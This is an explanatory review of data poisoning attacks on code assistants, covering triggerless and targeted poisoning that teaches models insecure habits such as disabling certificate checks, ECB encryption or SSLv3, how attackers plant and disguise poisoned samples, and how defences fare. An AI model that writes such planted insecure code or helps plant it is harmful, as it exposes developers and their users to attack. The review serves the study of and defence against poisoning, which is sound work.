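# Poisoning code assistants without a trigger: insecure coding habits and attacker-chosen packages

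## How a code assistant picks up habits from its training data

A code assistant is a language model that completes or writes computer code, either alone or as an agent that also runs commands. Examples include GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. These models learn programming from large collections of existing code, much of which comes from strangers on the internet. In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters some of the training examples so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. In a backdoor attack, the bad behaviour appears only when the user's request contains a trigger, a feature the attacker chose in advance. Triggerless poisoning instead teaches the model a bad habit, such as using weak encryption or a package the attacker owns, which appears in response to ordinary requests.

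### One task, two ways to write it

Many Python programmers fetch web pages with a free library named Requests, using a single line, `requests.get(url)`. The library first checks the server's certificate, a digital token that ties the server's identity to its encryption key. Adding `verify=False` inside the brackets turns off this check, and the program still fetches the page. According to the library's manual, Requests' *Advanced Usage*, the program will then accept any certificate, even an expired one or one for a different host. This makes it vulnerable to a man-in-the-middle attack, in which somebody on the network path poses as the server. Programmers do have honest reasons to use the setting, which the manual notes may be useful during local development or testing.

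An insecure pattern is code that works but has a known security weakness. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public list of types of software weakness called the Common Weakness Enumeration, and each entry is called a CWE. The entry for this pattern, *CWE-295*, covers software that fails to validate a certificate or validates it wrongly.

Certificate checking is commonly switched off in public Python code that calls `requests.get`. In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the files that call this function in two public collections. The check was off in 427 of 4,019 files in one collection and 471 of 4,124 in the other, about 11 percent of each. A model trained on public code therefore learns from many examples of calls with and without the check, even if no attacker has tampered with the data.

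### How counts become preferences

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Training changes the model's internal numbers so as to raise the probability of whatever came next in the examples. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security of Language Models for Code*, write the quantity that training minimises as an average of negative log-probabilities. In slightly simplified notation it is

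−(1/N) Σ log P(yₙ | xₙ),

where xₙ is the context in example n and yₙ is the code that followed it. Now take many examples with the same context, a share q of which switch the check off, and let p be the probability that the model gives to switching it off. These examples contribute −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) on average, and that sum is smallest when p equals q. A model that fitted its data perfectly would thus reproduce the proportions in it. With 11 percent in the data, it would drop the check in 11 percent of its answers. Nothing in the formula refers to safety.

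Code assistants are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model gains broad knowledge from huge mixed collections of code and documentation. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these collections also contain outdated and insecure code. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of a request and a good answer, which teaches the model to do what users ask. The small size of these later datasets helps an attacker, because a few hundred planted examples make up a much larger share of them than of the pretraining data.

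Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 100,000 examples, of which 1,000 fetch a web page, and 110 of those 1,000 switch the check off. An attacker then replaces 400 of the safe ones with unsafe ones. The poison rate, meaning poisoned samples as a share of the whole training set, is 0.4 percent. The local poison share, meaning poisoned samples as a share of the examples about the same task, is 40 percent. With the original 110, unsafe examples now make up 51 percent of the 1,000, so a poison rate that looks negligible can still make the unsafe version the majority for a task. If the assistant samples its answers according to their probabilities, it will drop the check about half the time. If it always prints the most likely continuation, it will go from never dropping the check to always dropping it.

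Researchers measure such an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of relevant test prompts on which the model produces what the attacker wanted. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines it more generally as the average score over test prompts, with each answer scored between 0 and 1. An ASR means little without the clean model's rate for comparison. In the invented case, the ASR under random drawing would be 51 percent, but 11 points of that were there before the attack.

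Real models do not copy proportions this neatly. A review of 114 papers on the subject by He and colleagues lists the model's architecture, the training method, the prompt and the way the tool chooses its output from the model's probabilities as influences alongside the data. It also found that few studies change one property of the dataset while holding everything else constant.

Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, came close to doing that. They fine-tuned a small version of DeepSeek-Coder, an openly available code model, on 4.4 million Python functions. Semgrep, a static analysis tool that searches source code for known bad patterns without running it, flagged at least one quality issue in 4.98 percent of the training functions. The fine-tuned model then wrote 551,000 functions, and 5.85 percent of them had an issue. Next, the team removed the flagged functions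 and those with broken syntax from the training data, and fine-tuned a second copy on the rest. On the same tasks, 2.16 percent of the second copy's functions had an issue. The two copies were about equally good at writing working code, solving 51 and 50 percent of a standard set of 164 programming problems.

The paper's breakdown by type implies that security issues in the output fell by only 45 percent, from roughly 5,000 to roughly 2,800, while issues of all kinds fell by 69 percent. Only about a fifth of the flawed training functions had a security problem. More than half of the issues that Semgrep found were breaches of good Python practice, such as a web request without a timeout or a file left open, which can make a program hang or run out of memory. Semgrep both cleaned the data and graded the output, so both steps would have missed any weakness that it does not recognise. Even so,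 the experiment is stronger evidence that a model's habits come from its data than a comparison between commercial products could be. Worryingly, a test of whether the code works would hardly have distinguished the two copies.

An attacker who wants `verify=False` has another advantage because the model can already write it. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) pushed a model towards this setting through user ratings alone. They suggest that it is easier to make a model favour an option it can already produce than to teach it something new.

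### Four kinds of planted behaviour

Planted behaviours differ in how many conditions a request must meet before the assistant writes the bad code. In the table, TLS is the encryption protocol used for secure web addresses, and hashing converts data into a short fingerprint, for instance to store passwords.

| Kind | What brings it out | In the web-page example |
|---|---|---|
| General habit | Any coding request | The assistant switches off security checks wherever a library allows it |
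| Task habit | Any request for one kind of task, such as all hashing or all TLS | The assistant drops the certificate check in every web request |
| Context habit | The task, plus an incidental feature of the surrounding code | The assistant drops the check only in files that import a certain web framework |
| Backdoor | The task, plus an explicit trigger | The assistant drops the check only after a comment with an odd phrase in it |

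General habits and task habits are triggerless. Fendley and colleagues formally call this case the "identity trigger", meaning that the attacker expects the bad behaviour without changing the test prompt. Other terms in the field still assume a trigger. For example, the glossary in Chen and colleagues defines a poisoned sample as an example that contains a trigger, so triggerless poisoning would involve no poisoned samples. A better, wider definition is a training example that the attacker has written or altered to teach a chosen behaviour.

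Context habits fall between task habits and backdoors. The feature that sets them off is already in the victim's code, so the attacker doesn't need to add anything to the prompt, as with a task habit. But the attacker chose that feature in advance, and a tester whose prompts lack it will see nothing wrong, as with a backdoor.

A task such as fetching a web page differs from a trigger, although it is also a condition and could be described as a very common trigger. A rough test is to remove the feature and ask whether the bad code could still be written. Code that makes no web request has no use for `verify=False`. Code that doesn't use the web framework can still make a request, so if the model adds `verify=False` only when the framework is present, the framework is acting as a trigger, since it has nothing to do with certificates.

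Even a code assistant's general insecure habits appear only in tasks that allow them. For example, an assistant that has learned to skip certificate checks has no certificate to check when it sorts a list. A backdoor needs both a suitable task and its trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) contrasts code models with general-purpose chat models, where poisoning usually depends less on the task.

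### What the attacker controls and wants

The attacker in this research is usually someone with few privileges. Yan and colleagues, in the same 2026 paper, assume an attacker who can put code into public repositories, such as those on GitHub, and inflate the repositories' popularity figures so that data collectors pick them up. An attacker could also poison shared datasets. Fendley and colleagues count more than 100,000 of these on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (2024), Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues argue that practitioners generally use such datasets without checking their security. Their experiment replaced safe code with unsafe code in fine-tuning pairs.

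Cotroneo and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the model's internals or settings and takes no part in its training or later use. This is data poisoning in the strict sense. Fendley and colleagues distinguish it from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure itself and gives the victim a finished model.

A poisoned sample without a trigger can look ordinary. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) describes a clean training pair as a task description and a secure piece of code. The attacker keeps the description word for word and replaces the code with an insecure version that does the same job, so a search for strange words in the descriptions will find nothing.

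The weakest part of this threat model is the step from publishing to training. An attacker can upload any amount of code but cannot be sure that anyone will collect it or that it will survive filtering. They also do not know how many honest examples of the same task the training set will contain, so they cannot predict the local poison share, the fraction of that task's examples that are poisoned. Experimenters typically add the poisoned code to the training set themselves, so their results only describe what happens after it gets there.

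The payload is the code that the attacker wants the model to produce, and there are two kinds. The first is an insecure pattern, which benefits the attacker only indirectly, because they still have to find software that contains the flaw and exploit it. If the flaw is a missing certificate check, for example, the attacker has to get onto the network path between the program and the server.

The attacker's other goal is to make the assistant recommend a particular package. Most programs rely on dependencies, which are outside packages that developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If the assistant recommends a package that the attacker owns and the developer installs and uses it, the attacker's code runs inside the developer's project with no further break-in. Clean models already prefer some packages over others, and an attacker could try to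 shift those preferences. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models systematically and strongly favor widely adopted libraries. This probably works against the attacker at first, because an obscure new package starts from close to zero in the training data, whereas `verify=False` starts from 11 percent.

### Reach and visibility

A habit without a trigger reaches every developer who asks for the task. The attacker doesn't have to get a phrase into anybody's prompt, or even know who the victims are. But testers who ask for the same task also get the bad code, so they could discover the attack. In the certificate case, the bad code is easy to recognise. GitHub's code scanner has a public rule, *Request without certificate validation*, which advises against ever using `verify=False` in a request.

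A trigger makes poisoning harder to detect. In *Poison with Style* (2026), the trigger was a coding style. For one type of weakness, the poisoned model wrote vulnerable code on 90.9 percent of prompts in that style and on 5.8 percent of prompts without it. The original model's rate was 3.4 percent. A tester who never used the style would need about 1,200 answers from each model to tell 5.8 percent from 3.4, by the usual sample-size formula (5 percent significance, 80 percent power). Detecting the jump from 11 to 51 percent in the invented example would take about 20 answers from each model.

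The tester still has to pick the right task. The scanning method of Yan and colleagues starts with a weakness the tester names and ordinary prompts whose answers could contain it. Methods that try to reconstruct a hidden trigger cannot help, because no trigger exists. General benchmarks help little, since they mostly test whether code runs correctly, and code with an insecure pattern does. A habit limited to a task that nobody audits may go unnoticed for as long as a backdoor would. Finding the habit also does not show where it came from. A model that sometimes leaves out the certificate check may have learned this from public code, where one file in nine leaves it out.

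## The 2021 experiments on poisoned autocompletion

Research on poisoned code assistants began with tools that could only finish a line. These autocompletion models offered the programmer a short menu of likely next words, often with a percentage beside each. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2021) tried to make two such models recommend insecure settings by planting a few hundred altered files in their training data.

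In their paper, Schuster and colleagues use the word "trigger" for the place in a program where the developer has to choose a setting, such as an encryption mode. This report calls that a task rather than a trigger, so it classes the paper's "untargeted" attack, which affects anyone who reaches such a line, as triggerless poisoning. In their conference talk, they stressed that their attacks are not backdoors, because the attacker never has to modify the victim's code.

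### Three weak settings

The team called its payloads "baits" and tested three of them. The first was ECB mode for AES, a standard algorithm that encrypts data in 16-byte blocks. A mode is a rule for handling successive blocks. ECB encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks of data produce identical blocks of ciphertext, and an eavesdropper can see where the data repeats without decrypting it.

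The second bait was SSLv3, a long-deprecated forerunner of TLS with flaws that let an attacker on the network path steal web credentials. The names in Python's `ssl` module make the use of SSLv3 easy to miss. The most common option, `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`, allows modern TLS versions and excludes SSLv3, despite its name. The insecure option, `PROTOCOL_SSLv3`, is one character shorter and was the default for some functions until 2016.

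The third was a low iteration count in password-based encryption, where a program turns a password into a key by running a hash function many times. The repetition briefly delays the rightful user, but an attacker faces the same delay with every guess. The paper cites a guideline of at least 1,000 iterations. With a count of 1, the example on the team's slides, an attacker could test guesses about a thousand times faster.

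### Making and planting the files

To make the poisoned files, Schuster and colleagues collected lines from popular repositories in which programmers had chosen one of these settings. They changed the choice to the insecure one and inserted the line at a random point in another real file. They made 800 such files for each bait. For ECB and SSLv3, they added 800 more that used the same modules for other purposes, so that the model would not suggest the bait every time those modules were mentioned. They made sure that the files were valid Python, but the programs did not have to work because training does not involve running them.

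The 800 poisoned files were a small part of a training set drawn from 2,800 repositories, but the local poison share for ECB, meaning the poisoned fraction of the files that chose an AES mode, was probably above half. Only 2 percent of the repositories, or about 56, chose an AES mode anywhere. The poisoned files outnumbered the clean ones unless those repositories averaged more than 14 such files each.

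The team tried both data poisoning and model poisoning. Any repository owner can attempt data poisoning, and it is easy to make a repository look popular. About 600 stars, GitHub's version of likes, put a Python repository among the top 5,000, and online services offered stars for sale. For model poisoning, the team fine-tuned an already trained model directly on the files, concentrating the training on the planted choices. This is more powerful but requires access, for instance to the server of a company that trains models for others. Developers might not notice the change, because they typically keep a history of every line of code but not of a model's internal numbers.

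Pythia, which Microsoft had used in its IntelliCode extension, represents a program as a syntax tree and ignores comments. It predicts only attributes, the names that follow a dot, so it could not learn the iteration-count bait. GPT-2, an OpenAI language model whose design was the basis for the autocompleter Deep TabNine, processes code and comments as plain text. Schuster and colleagues trained their own versions of both models rather than attacking the products.

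### What the untargeted attack achieved

For the main test, the team inserted lines that called for one of the three choices into 1,500 unseen files and recorded the probability each model gave the bait. For ECB and SSLv3, they dropped suggestions that the module did not offer and rescaled the rest to total 100 percent, as an editor might. The table shows the average confidence in the bait and, in the last column, how often the bait was the model's first suggestion.

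| System and bait | Confidence, clean model | Confidence, data poisoning | Confidence, model poisoning | First suggestion, clean → data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 7.8% | 88.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% → 100.0% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 21.4% | 60.9% | 91.5% | 2.2% → 90.5% |
| GPT-2, low iteration count | 8.0% | 24.5% | 100.0% | 0.6% → 77.4% |
| Pythia, ECB | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
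| Pythia, SSLv3 | 0.0% | 36.9% | 87.6% | 0.0% → 39.5% |

How often a poisoned tool suggests a weak iteration count depends on how it picks its output. After data poisoning, GPT-2 gave the weak count only a quarter of the probability but ranked it first in 77 percent of the files, because the rest of the probability was spread over many other numbers. A tool that samples would write the weak count about one time in four, while a tool that always takes the most likely option would write it about three times in four.

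The ECB attack failed completely on Pythia, and the paper does not explain why. It notes that ECB appeared among Pythia's top five suggestions in 92 percent of files after data poisoning, up from 73 percent before. This increase means little, since AES has only a handful of modes to suggest. The clean GPT-2 model already had ECB in its top five every time.

The main test is weakened by its files' resemblance to the poisoned ones. Both consist of a real line inserted into a program that may have nothing to do with encryption, whereas a developer's own file would contain other code leading up to the choice. Three case studies on real projects partly address this weakness. In one, a small remote-control program called basicRAT, the clean GPT-2 model assigned a probability of 92 percent to the safer CBC mode and 4 percent to ECB. Untargeted model poisoning raised ECB to 100 percent, and the baits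 in the other two projects also reached 100 percent. The team did not repeat the case studies with data poisoning, which is the more realistic threat.

Those case studies also showed that the first choice in a file matters most, because the model tends to repeat what the developer picked earlier. Accepting one bad suggestion makes another more likely, and a developer who has already typed the safe mode gets some protection.

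The model's confidence in the bait also followed the mix of examples, much as the training formula predicts. When Schuster and colleagues balanced insecure choices with harmless ones in a trial of untargeted model poisoning, that confidence settled at around 50 percent instead of 100.

Ordinary quality checks would have missed the data poisoning. The clean GPT-2 model had the right attribute among its top five suggestions 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 92.6 to 92.9 percent for the data-poisoned versions. A narrower check might have raised suspicion, because the poisoned models were less accurate on other attributes of the two affected modules. Their first suggestion was right 29 percent of the time instead of 41 percent for SSL, and 50 percent instead of 60 percent for AES.

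### Aiming at one repository

The targeted attack tries to make the model suggest the bait only to one project, company or developer. The attacker looks for text that appears in most of the target's files and almost nowhere else, such as an author's name or the import of an in-house module. Poisoned files with this text contain the insecure choice, and matching files without it contain a secure one, so the model learns a context habit of suggesting the insecure choice when the text is present.

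The targeted attack worked very well on GPT-2 with model poisoning. Average confidence in ECB rose from 8 to 73 percent in the targeted repositories and fell from 8 to 0.3 percent elsewhere, which made the model safer for other users. Data poisoning was much less precise. It raised confidence in ECB to 49 percent in the targeted repositories but also to 32 percent in the others, and for the iteration count the figures were 40 and 37 percent. An attacker who poisons public data to target one company may therefore get a weaker version of the untargeted attack. Pythia separated the two groups better for SSLv3, with 92 percent confidence in the targeted repositories and 12.5 percent in the others.

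Targeting also takes more work. For data poisoning on GPT-2, the team used 6,000 files per target, half of them insecure and half secure. The attacker needs a sample of the target's code, and the target needs a recognisable signature. Pythia cannot see comments, and when the team left them out, three features were enough to cover more than half of a repository's files in only about 50 percent of repositories. The experiments used repositories with good signatures, so an attacker who chose a target for other reasons would probably get worse results.

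The signature also makes a targeted attack easier to detect, because a company can search the training data for its own distinctive text. Schuster and colleagues expect this to work, though it protects one target at a time and the people training the model would not know every name to look for. This kind of search can't find an untargeted attack, which has no signature.

### Defences and their false positives

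A defender who knows the bait can search the training data for it. For the harder case, in which the defender doesn't know the bait, the team tested two methods that look for poisoned files by their effect on the model. Activation clustering sorts files into two groups according to the model's internal activity and treats one group as poisoned. The spectral signature method flags files that stand out along the direction in which the model's internal representations vary most. Both methods need examples of poisoned files, and the team gave them the attacker's own, which favors the defender.

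The table shows the results for the untargeted attack. The false positive rate is the share of clean files that a method wrongly flags.

| System and bait | Clustering: false positives | Clustering: poison caught | Spectral: false positives | Spectral: poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 81.0% | 86.0% | 83.2% | 80.0% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 45.0% | 75.0% | 48.8% | 43.0% |
| Pythia, ECB | 87.5% | 100.0% | 54.8% | 39.0% |
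| Pythia, SSLv3 | 33.6% | 100.0% | 20.5% | 98.0% |

In three of the four cases, the spectral method flagged clean files at a higher rate than poisoned ones, which is worse than picking files at random. Even in its best case, it would discard about 21 clean files for each poisoned one if one file in a hundred were poisoned. Improta found in 2025 that both methods still have difficulty detecting triggerless poisoning.

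The third defence, fine-pruning, repairs the finished model instead of filtering its data. The team removed the 80 percent of units in GPT-2's last layer that were least active, then fine-tuned the model on clean code. After untargeted data poisoning, this cut the model's confidence in ECB from 88.2 to 0.2 percent, well below the clean model's 7.8, and its confidence in SSLv3 from 60.9 to 1.3. On Pythia, confidence in SSLv3 fell only from 36.9 to 9.3 percent. Fine-pruning lowered top-five accuracy by about 2 points for GPT-2 and 7 for Pythia, far more than the poisoning had. It also requires the defender to have a trustworthy collection of clean code, which is probably too small to train the model on alone.

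### What newer models have confirmed

Much of this study reflects the technology of 2020. GPT-2 had over 100 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and both models chose a single item from a menu, while current assistants write whole functions and programs.

Later researchers repeated the basic attack on larger models, mostly as a baseline for stealthier ones. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) ran it on two models from Salesforce's CodeGen family, with four other weaknesses and payloads longer than one word. They poisoned 160 of 80,000 fine-tuning files. The smaller model, with 350 million parameters, produced the payload in at least one of ten attempts on 42 percent of prompts, and the larger, with 2.7 billion, did so on 35 percent. This is a lenient measure, since 42 percent would correspond to a chance of only about 5 percent per attempt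 if every prompt were equally susceptible. The attack therefore still worked, but these figures cannot be compared directly with the confidence scores from 2021.

Aghakhani and colleagues also repeated the targeted attack for one weakness, with success rates close to those of the untargeted attack. Fine-pruning was less effective in their tests, only reducing the share of prompts on which the payload appeared from 80 to 55 percent, but they removed far fewer units. Their own attack and the later CodeBreaker by Yan and colleagues (2024) mainly addressed a different limitation of the original attack, that static analysis can find insecure code left in plain view.

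Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, tested the iteration-count bait on CodeGen with a trigger and a disguised payload. The bait appeared in 68 percent of completions from the 350-million-parameter model, but in 2 percent at 2 billion parameters and 19 percent at 6 billion. They suspect that the disguise caused the drop, because it relied on the model copying only the "20" from the year 2023, and the larger models often copied the whole number. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether larger models resist the plain version.

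The best evidence for the triggerless attack on newer models comes from the 2026 scanning study by Yan and colleagues. They poisoned CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2, each with about 7 billion parameters, both with and without triggers. Every model poisoned without a trigger wrote the insecure code when given its first token. This is a good sign that the models had learned the habit, although the hint makes it a weaker test than an unmodified prompt. One of the three payloads disabled certificate checks, but none used ECB, SSLv3 or a low iteration count.

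## Swapping safe code for unsafe code in fine-tuning pairs

The autocompletion experiments planted whole files and affected only the line where a developer chose a setting. Newer assistants write code from plain-English descriptions, and developers often fine-tune them on descriptions paired with matching code. In 2024 Cotroneo and colleagues tested a triggerless way to poison such pairs, which keeps the description and replaces the safe code with unsafe code.

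### How little has to change

One of the paper's examples is a Python program that sets up an SSL context, the object that holds the settings for an encrypted connection. The safe version requires a valid certificate and checks that it belongs to the right host. Changing two tokens, `True` to `False` and `CERT_REQUIRED` to `CERT_NONE`, turns both checks off. This is the same weakness as `verify=False`, CWE-295. Another example changes a single number to shorten an encryption key from 2048 to 1024 bits. The program still encrypts and decrypts, so it would pass a functional test, but the key is easier to break. A third changes one function name, so that the program sends its email unencrypted.

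To run the attack, the team built a dataset, PoisonPy, from two existing collections for testing the security of generated code. It contains 823 descriptions, each with a short piece of Python. For 255 of them, the team had both an unsafe version and a safe one that follows MITRE's advice for fixing the weakness. The unsafe versions cover 24 CWEs, which the team sorted into three groups.

| Group | What goes wrong | CWEs | Unsafe samples | Test prompts |
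|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taint propagation | Unchecked input from a user reaches a sensitive operation, such as a system command | 13 | 109 | 34 |
| Insecure configuration | Bad settings for certificates, privileges, error messages or XML files | 4 | 73 | 33 |
| Data protection | Weak encryption, data sent in the clear, or unsafe loading of stored data | 7 | 73 | 33 |

The team trained three models on this data. They trained Seq2Seq, an older design, from scratch on PoisonPy alone. They fine-tuned CodeBERT and CodeT5+, which had already learned from large amounts of public code. In each experiment, they poisoned the data with one group of weaknesses, then tested the models with prompts for tasks where those flaws could appear.

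Several of the researchers independently checked every answer for flaws. They did this by hand because the scanners they considered need complete programs, and the models often wrote fragments.

### What the poisoned models wrote

None of the models wrote vulnerable code when the training data contained no poison. The table shows the results after the team replaced safe code with unsafe code in 20 pairs, or 2.9 percent of the training set. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

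| Model | No poison | Taint propagation | Insecure configuration | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0% | 12% (4 of 34) | 27% (9 of 33) | 33% (11 of 33) |
| CodeT5+ | 0% | 41% (14 of 34) | 36% (12 of 33) | 33% (11 of 33) |
| Seq2Seq | 0% | 9% (3 of 34) | 9% (3 of 33) | 6% (2 of 33) |

The team then varied the number of swapped pairs from 5 to 40, which is 0.7 to 5.8 percent of the training set. For the two pretrained models, every five additional pairs raised the ASR by about 5 points on average. The highest ASR in the study was about 81 percent.

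Seq2Seq's low figures are weak evidence that it resists poisoning. It was bad at writing code in general, and a model must be able to write a working encryption call before it can write a subtly broken one. Across the experiments, models whose code was closer to the correct answer tended to have a higher ASR, with a correlation of 0.44. This suggests that the ability to learn from examples is also what makes a model easy to poison.

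Averaged over all models and amounts of poison, the ASR was 28.5 percent for data-protection flaws, 24.1 percent for configuration flaws and 18.9 percent for taint propagation. Cotroneo and colleagues attribute the differences to the size of the change. A data-protection flaw often involves only one function name or parameter, whereas taint problems span several lines, and the unsafe samples in that group were about 40 percent longer. There is some support for this outside coding. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) taught models to slip a chosen word into their poems, and the ASR fell from 34 percent for 100-word poems to 11 percent for 1,000-word ones.

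A second possible explanation is the number of competing safe examples. If the 33 data-protection test prompts came from the 73 tasks in that group, at most 40 tasks were left for training. Twenty poisoned samples would then make up at least half of the training examples for such tasks, and 40 would make up all of them. The same goes for configuration flaws. In the taint group, up to 75 tasks were left, so 20 poisoned samples could be as little as 27 percent and 40 could be 53 percent. The local poison share may therefore have been lowest in the group with the lowest average ASR. The peak of 81 percent fits 27 of 33 prompts, which suggests it came from one of the two smaller groups, where the model had probably seen almost no safe versions of the tasks in the test.

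The ranking of flaw types is only approximate. CodeT5+ wrote taint flaws most often at 20 samples, and flaw type accounted for only 4 percent of the variation in attack success rate across the 72 experiments. The amount of poison accounted for 37 percent and the choice of model for 35 percent.

### Why the code looked as good as before

Cotroneo and colleagues measured code quality by edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn the model's answer into a reference solution. They scaled it so that 100 percent means the two are identical. After poisoning, CodeBERT's average score went from 46.0 to 46.6 percent and CodeT5+'s from 48.2 to 47.6. Neither change was statistically significant. Seq2Seq's score improved from 26.8 to 29.7, probably because unsafe code leaves out security checks and is shorter and easier to write.

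A drop would have been surprising. The attacker altered at most 6 percent of the pairs, the new code did the same job as the old, and the answers differed from safe ones by a few characters. Edit distance barely changes when an answer has a key length of 1024 where the reference has 2048, even if every relevant answer contains it. The measure also doesn't show whether the code runs, and with a score of 48 percent, much of it might not. The finding that quality held up is believable mainly because of how the attack works, and less because of this test.

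### How far to trust the percentages

Each ASR is calculated from 33 or 34 prompts. CodeT5+ got 14 of 34 wrong in one group, and the usual 95 percent interval for that result is about 26 to 58 percent, so its results don't show a real difference between the three groups. Two or three unsafe answers from Seq2Seq in any one experiment could be chance, but 8 out of 100 across all three, compared with none without poison, probably are not. The 72 experiments also covered each combination of model, group and amount of poison only once, so a lucky or unlucky training run would look the same as a real effect.

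The models are small and old by current standards. CodeT5+, the most capable, had 220 million parameters. The training set was also tiny, with about 690 pairs if 20 samples are 2.9 percent of it. Cotroneo and colleagues argue that datasets of around 1,000 samples are normal for fine-tuning. A company that adapts a model to one narrow job may well use that few, but commercial assistants learn from far more.

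PoisonPy was also unusually tidy. The team removed filler words from the descriptions and replaced specific names and values with numbered placeholders, leaving an average of 10 tokens per description. Test prompts written in this style resemble the training data more closely than a developer's own request would, so a model can more easily carry the insecure habit over to them. Every answer in the clean training set was safe, whereas in the public data an attacker would find, one in nine files that use `requests.get` already skips the certificate check. Improta later found PoisonPy too small and extended it to 1,610 pairs to test detection methods.

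The basic result still holds. Changing a few tokens in 20 pairs raised the share of unsafe answers from zero to between a quarter and a third, which is a large effect for a pretrained model. I would treat only the exact percentages as specific to this dataset.

### Making unsafe versions automatically

The team wrote and checked its samples by hand, which limits how many an attacker could produce. *Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code* (Improta, 2023) proposes automating this work. Researchers already train models to repair code using pairs of faulty and corrected programs. Reversing the pairs would train a model to turn safe programs into unsafe ones, in any language for which such pairs exist. This is a position paper without results, so it doesn't show how often the output would still work or contain the intended flaw. If the idea works, attackers would need very little effort to write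 poisoned samples, but they would still have to get them into somebody's training data.

In PoisonPy, each unsafe sample replaced a safe one, which assumes that the attacker can edit the dataset or pass off an altered copy as the original. Improta also describes an attacker who can only publish code and hope that a crawler collects it. That attacker adds unsafe examples without removing safe ones. If a dataset has 40 safe examples of a task, replacing 20 makes half of the examples unsafe, while adding 20 makes only a third of the new total unsafe.

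### Number or share

The size of PoisonPy was fixed, so the number of poisoned samples and their share of the data always rose together, and the experiment cannot show which of the two matters. If the share matters, a huge training set offers some protection because its clean examples dilute the poison. But a huge training set is probably easier to poison if only the number matters, because it takes in more code from strangers.

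The best-known evidence on how many poisoned documents an attack needs comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

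This is a strong result for the kind of attack it tested. The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues also found that continued training on clean text slowly wore away a backdoor, and that their pretraining attacks stopped working after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

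The figure of 250 does not carry over to triggerless poisoning. Under the training formula, an example is offset only by other examples that share its context. A trigger phrase appears in the poisoned documents and practically nowhere else, so close to 100 percent of the examples in that context are poisoned, no matter how much clean text surrounds them. Without a trigger, the context is the task itself, so every clean program that makes a secure connection weakens the insecure habit.

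The fine-tuning experiments in the same paper fit this reading. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, but the added examples were harmless requests. For harmful requests, the team always used as many clean examples, in which the model refused, as poisoned ones. The poison share among harmful requests therefore stayed at 50 percent, and the trigger distinguished the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

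With a trigger, clean examples of the same task can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. When the team mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered in German 72 percent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The model apparently learned from the ordinary lists that the name mattered. In nine versions of the experiment, the team removed the names from all examples, and the rate fell to zero each time, even where it had exceeded 90 percent.

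This supports the idea that a trigger protects poison from contradiction, but I wouldn't rely on it too heavily for code. The lists contained no German, and the model picked up the habit from traces that no reader could see. A line that disables a certificate check shows the model an insecure habit much more plainly.

If clean examples of a task keep a model from learning a bad habit, very little poison should be enough when the data contains no such examples. Sun and colleagues found roughly this. They fine-tuned 12 models on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks, plus 10 poisoned examples of a different task, writing a poem from a title. The poisoned poems all mentioned something the attacker had chosen, such as a year or a country, and there was no trigger. The data contained no clean poems, so the local poison share was 100 percent. The average attack success rate across all versions of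 the attack was 39 percent, and 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70 percent in the most vulnerable configuration. On unrelated tasks, the attacker's words appeared in about 0.5 percent of answers.

The two measures can be far apart. Suppose, for example, that an attacker gets 100 poisoned samples into a training set of a million.

| Training set | Examples of the task | Poison rate | Local poison share |
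|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million, poison aimed at TLS | 2,000 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 10 million with the same mix, poison aimed at TLS | 20,000 | 0.001% | 0.5% |
| 1 million, poison aimed at a rarely used library | 150 | 0.01% | 67% |

In the first row, a model that copied its data perfectly would write the planted flaw in one TLS answer out of 20 if it sampled, and never if it always chose the most likely code. To make unsafe code the majority, the attacker would have to add more than 1,900 samples to the 1,900 clean ones, assuming those are all safe. In the second row, the same 100 samples have almost no effect. In the third, they outnumber the clean ones, but few developers will ask for that task. An attacker without a trigger therefore has to choose between reaching many developers and keeping the number of poisoned samples small, a tradeoff that a trigger avoids.

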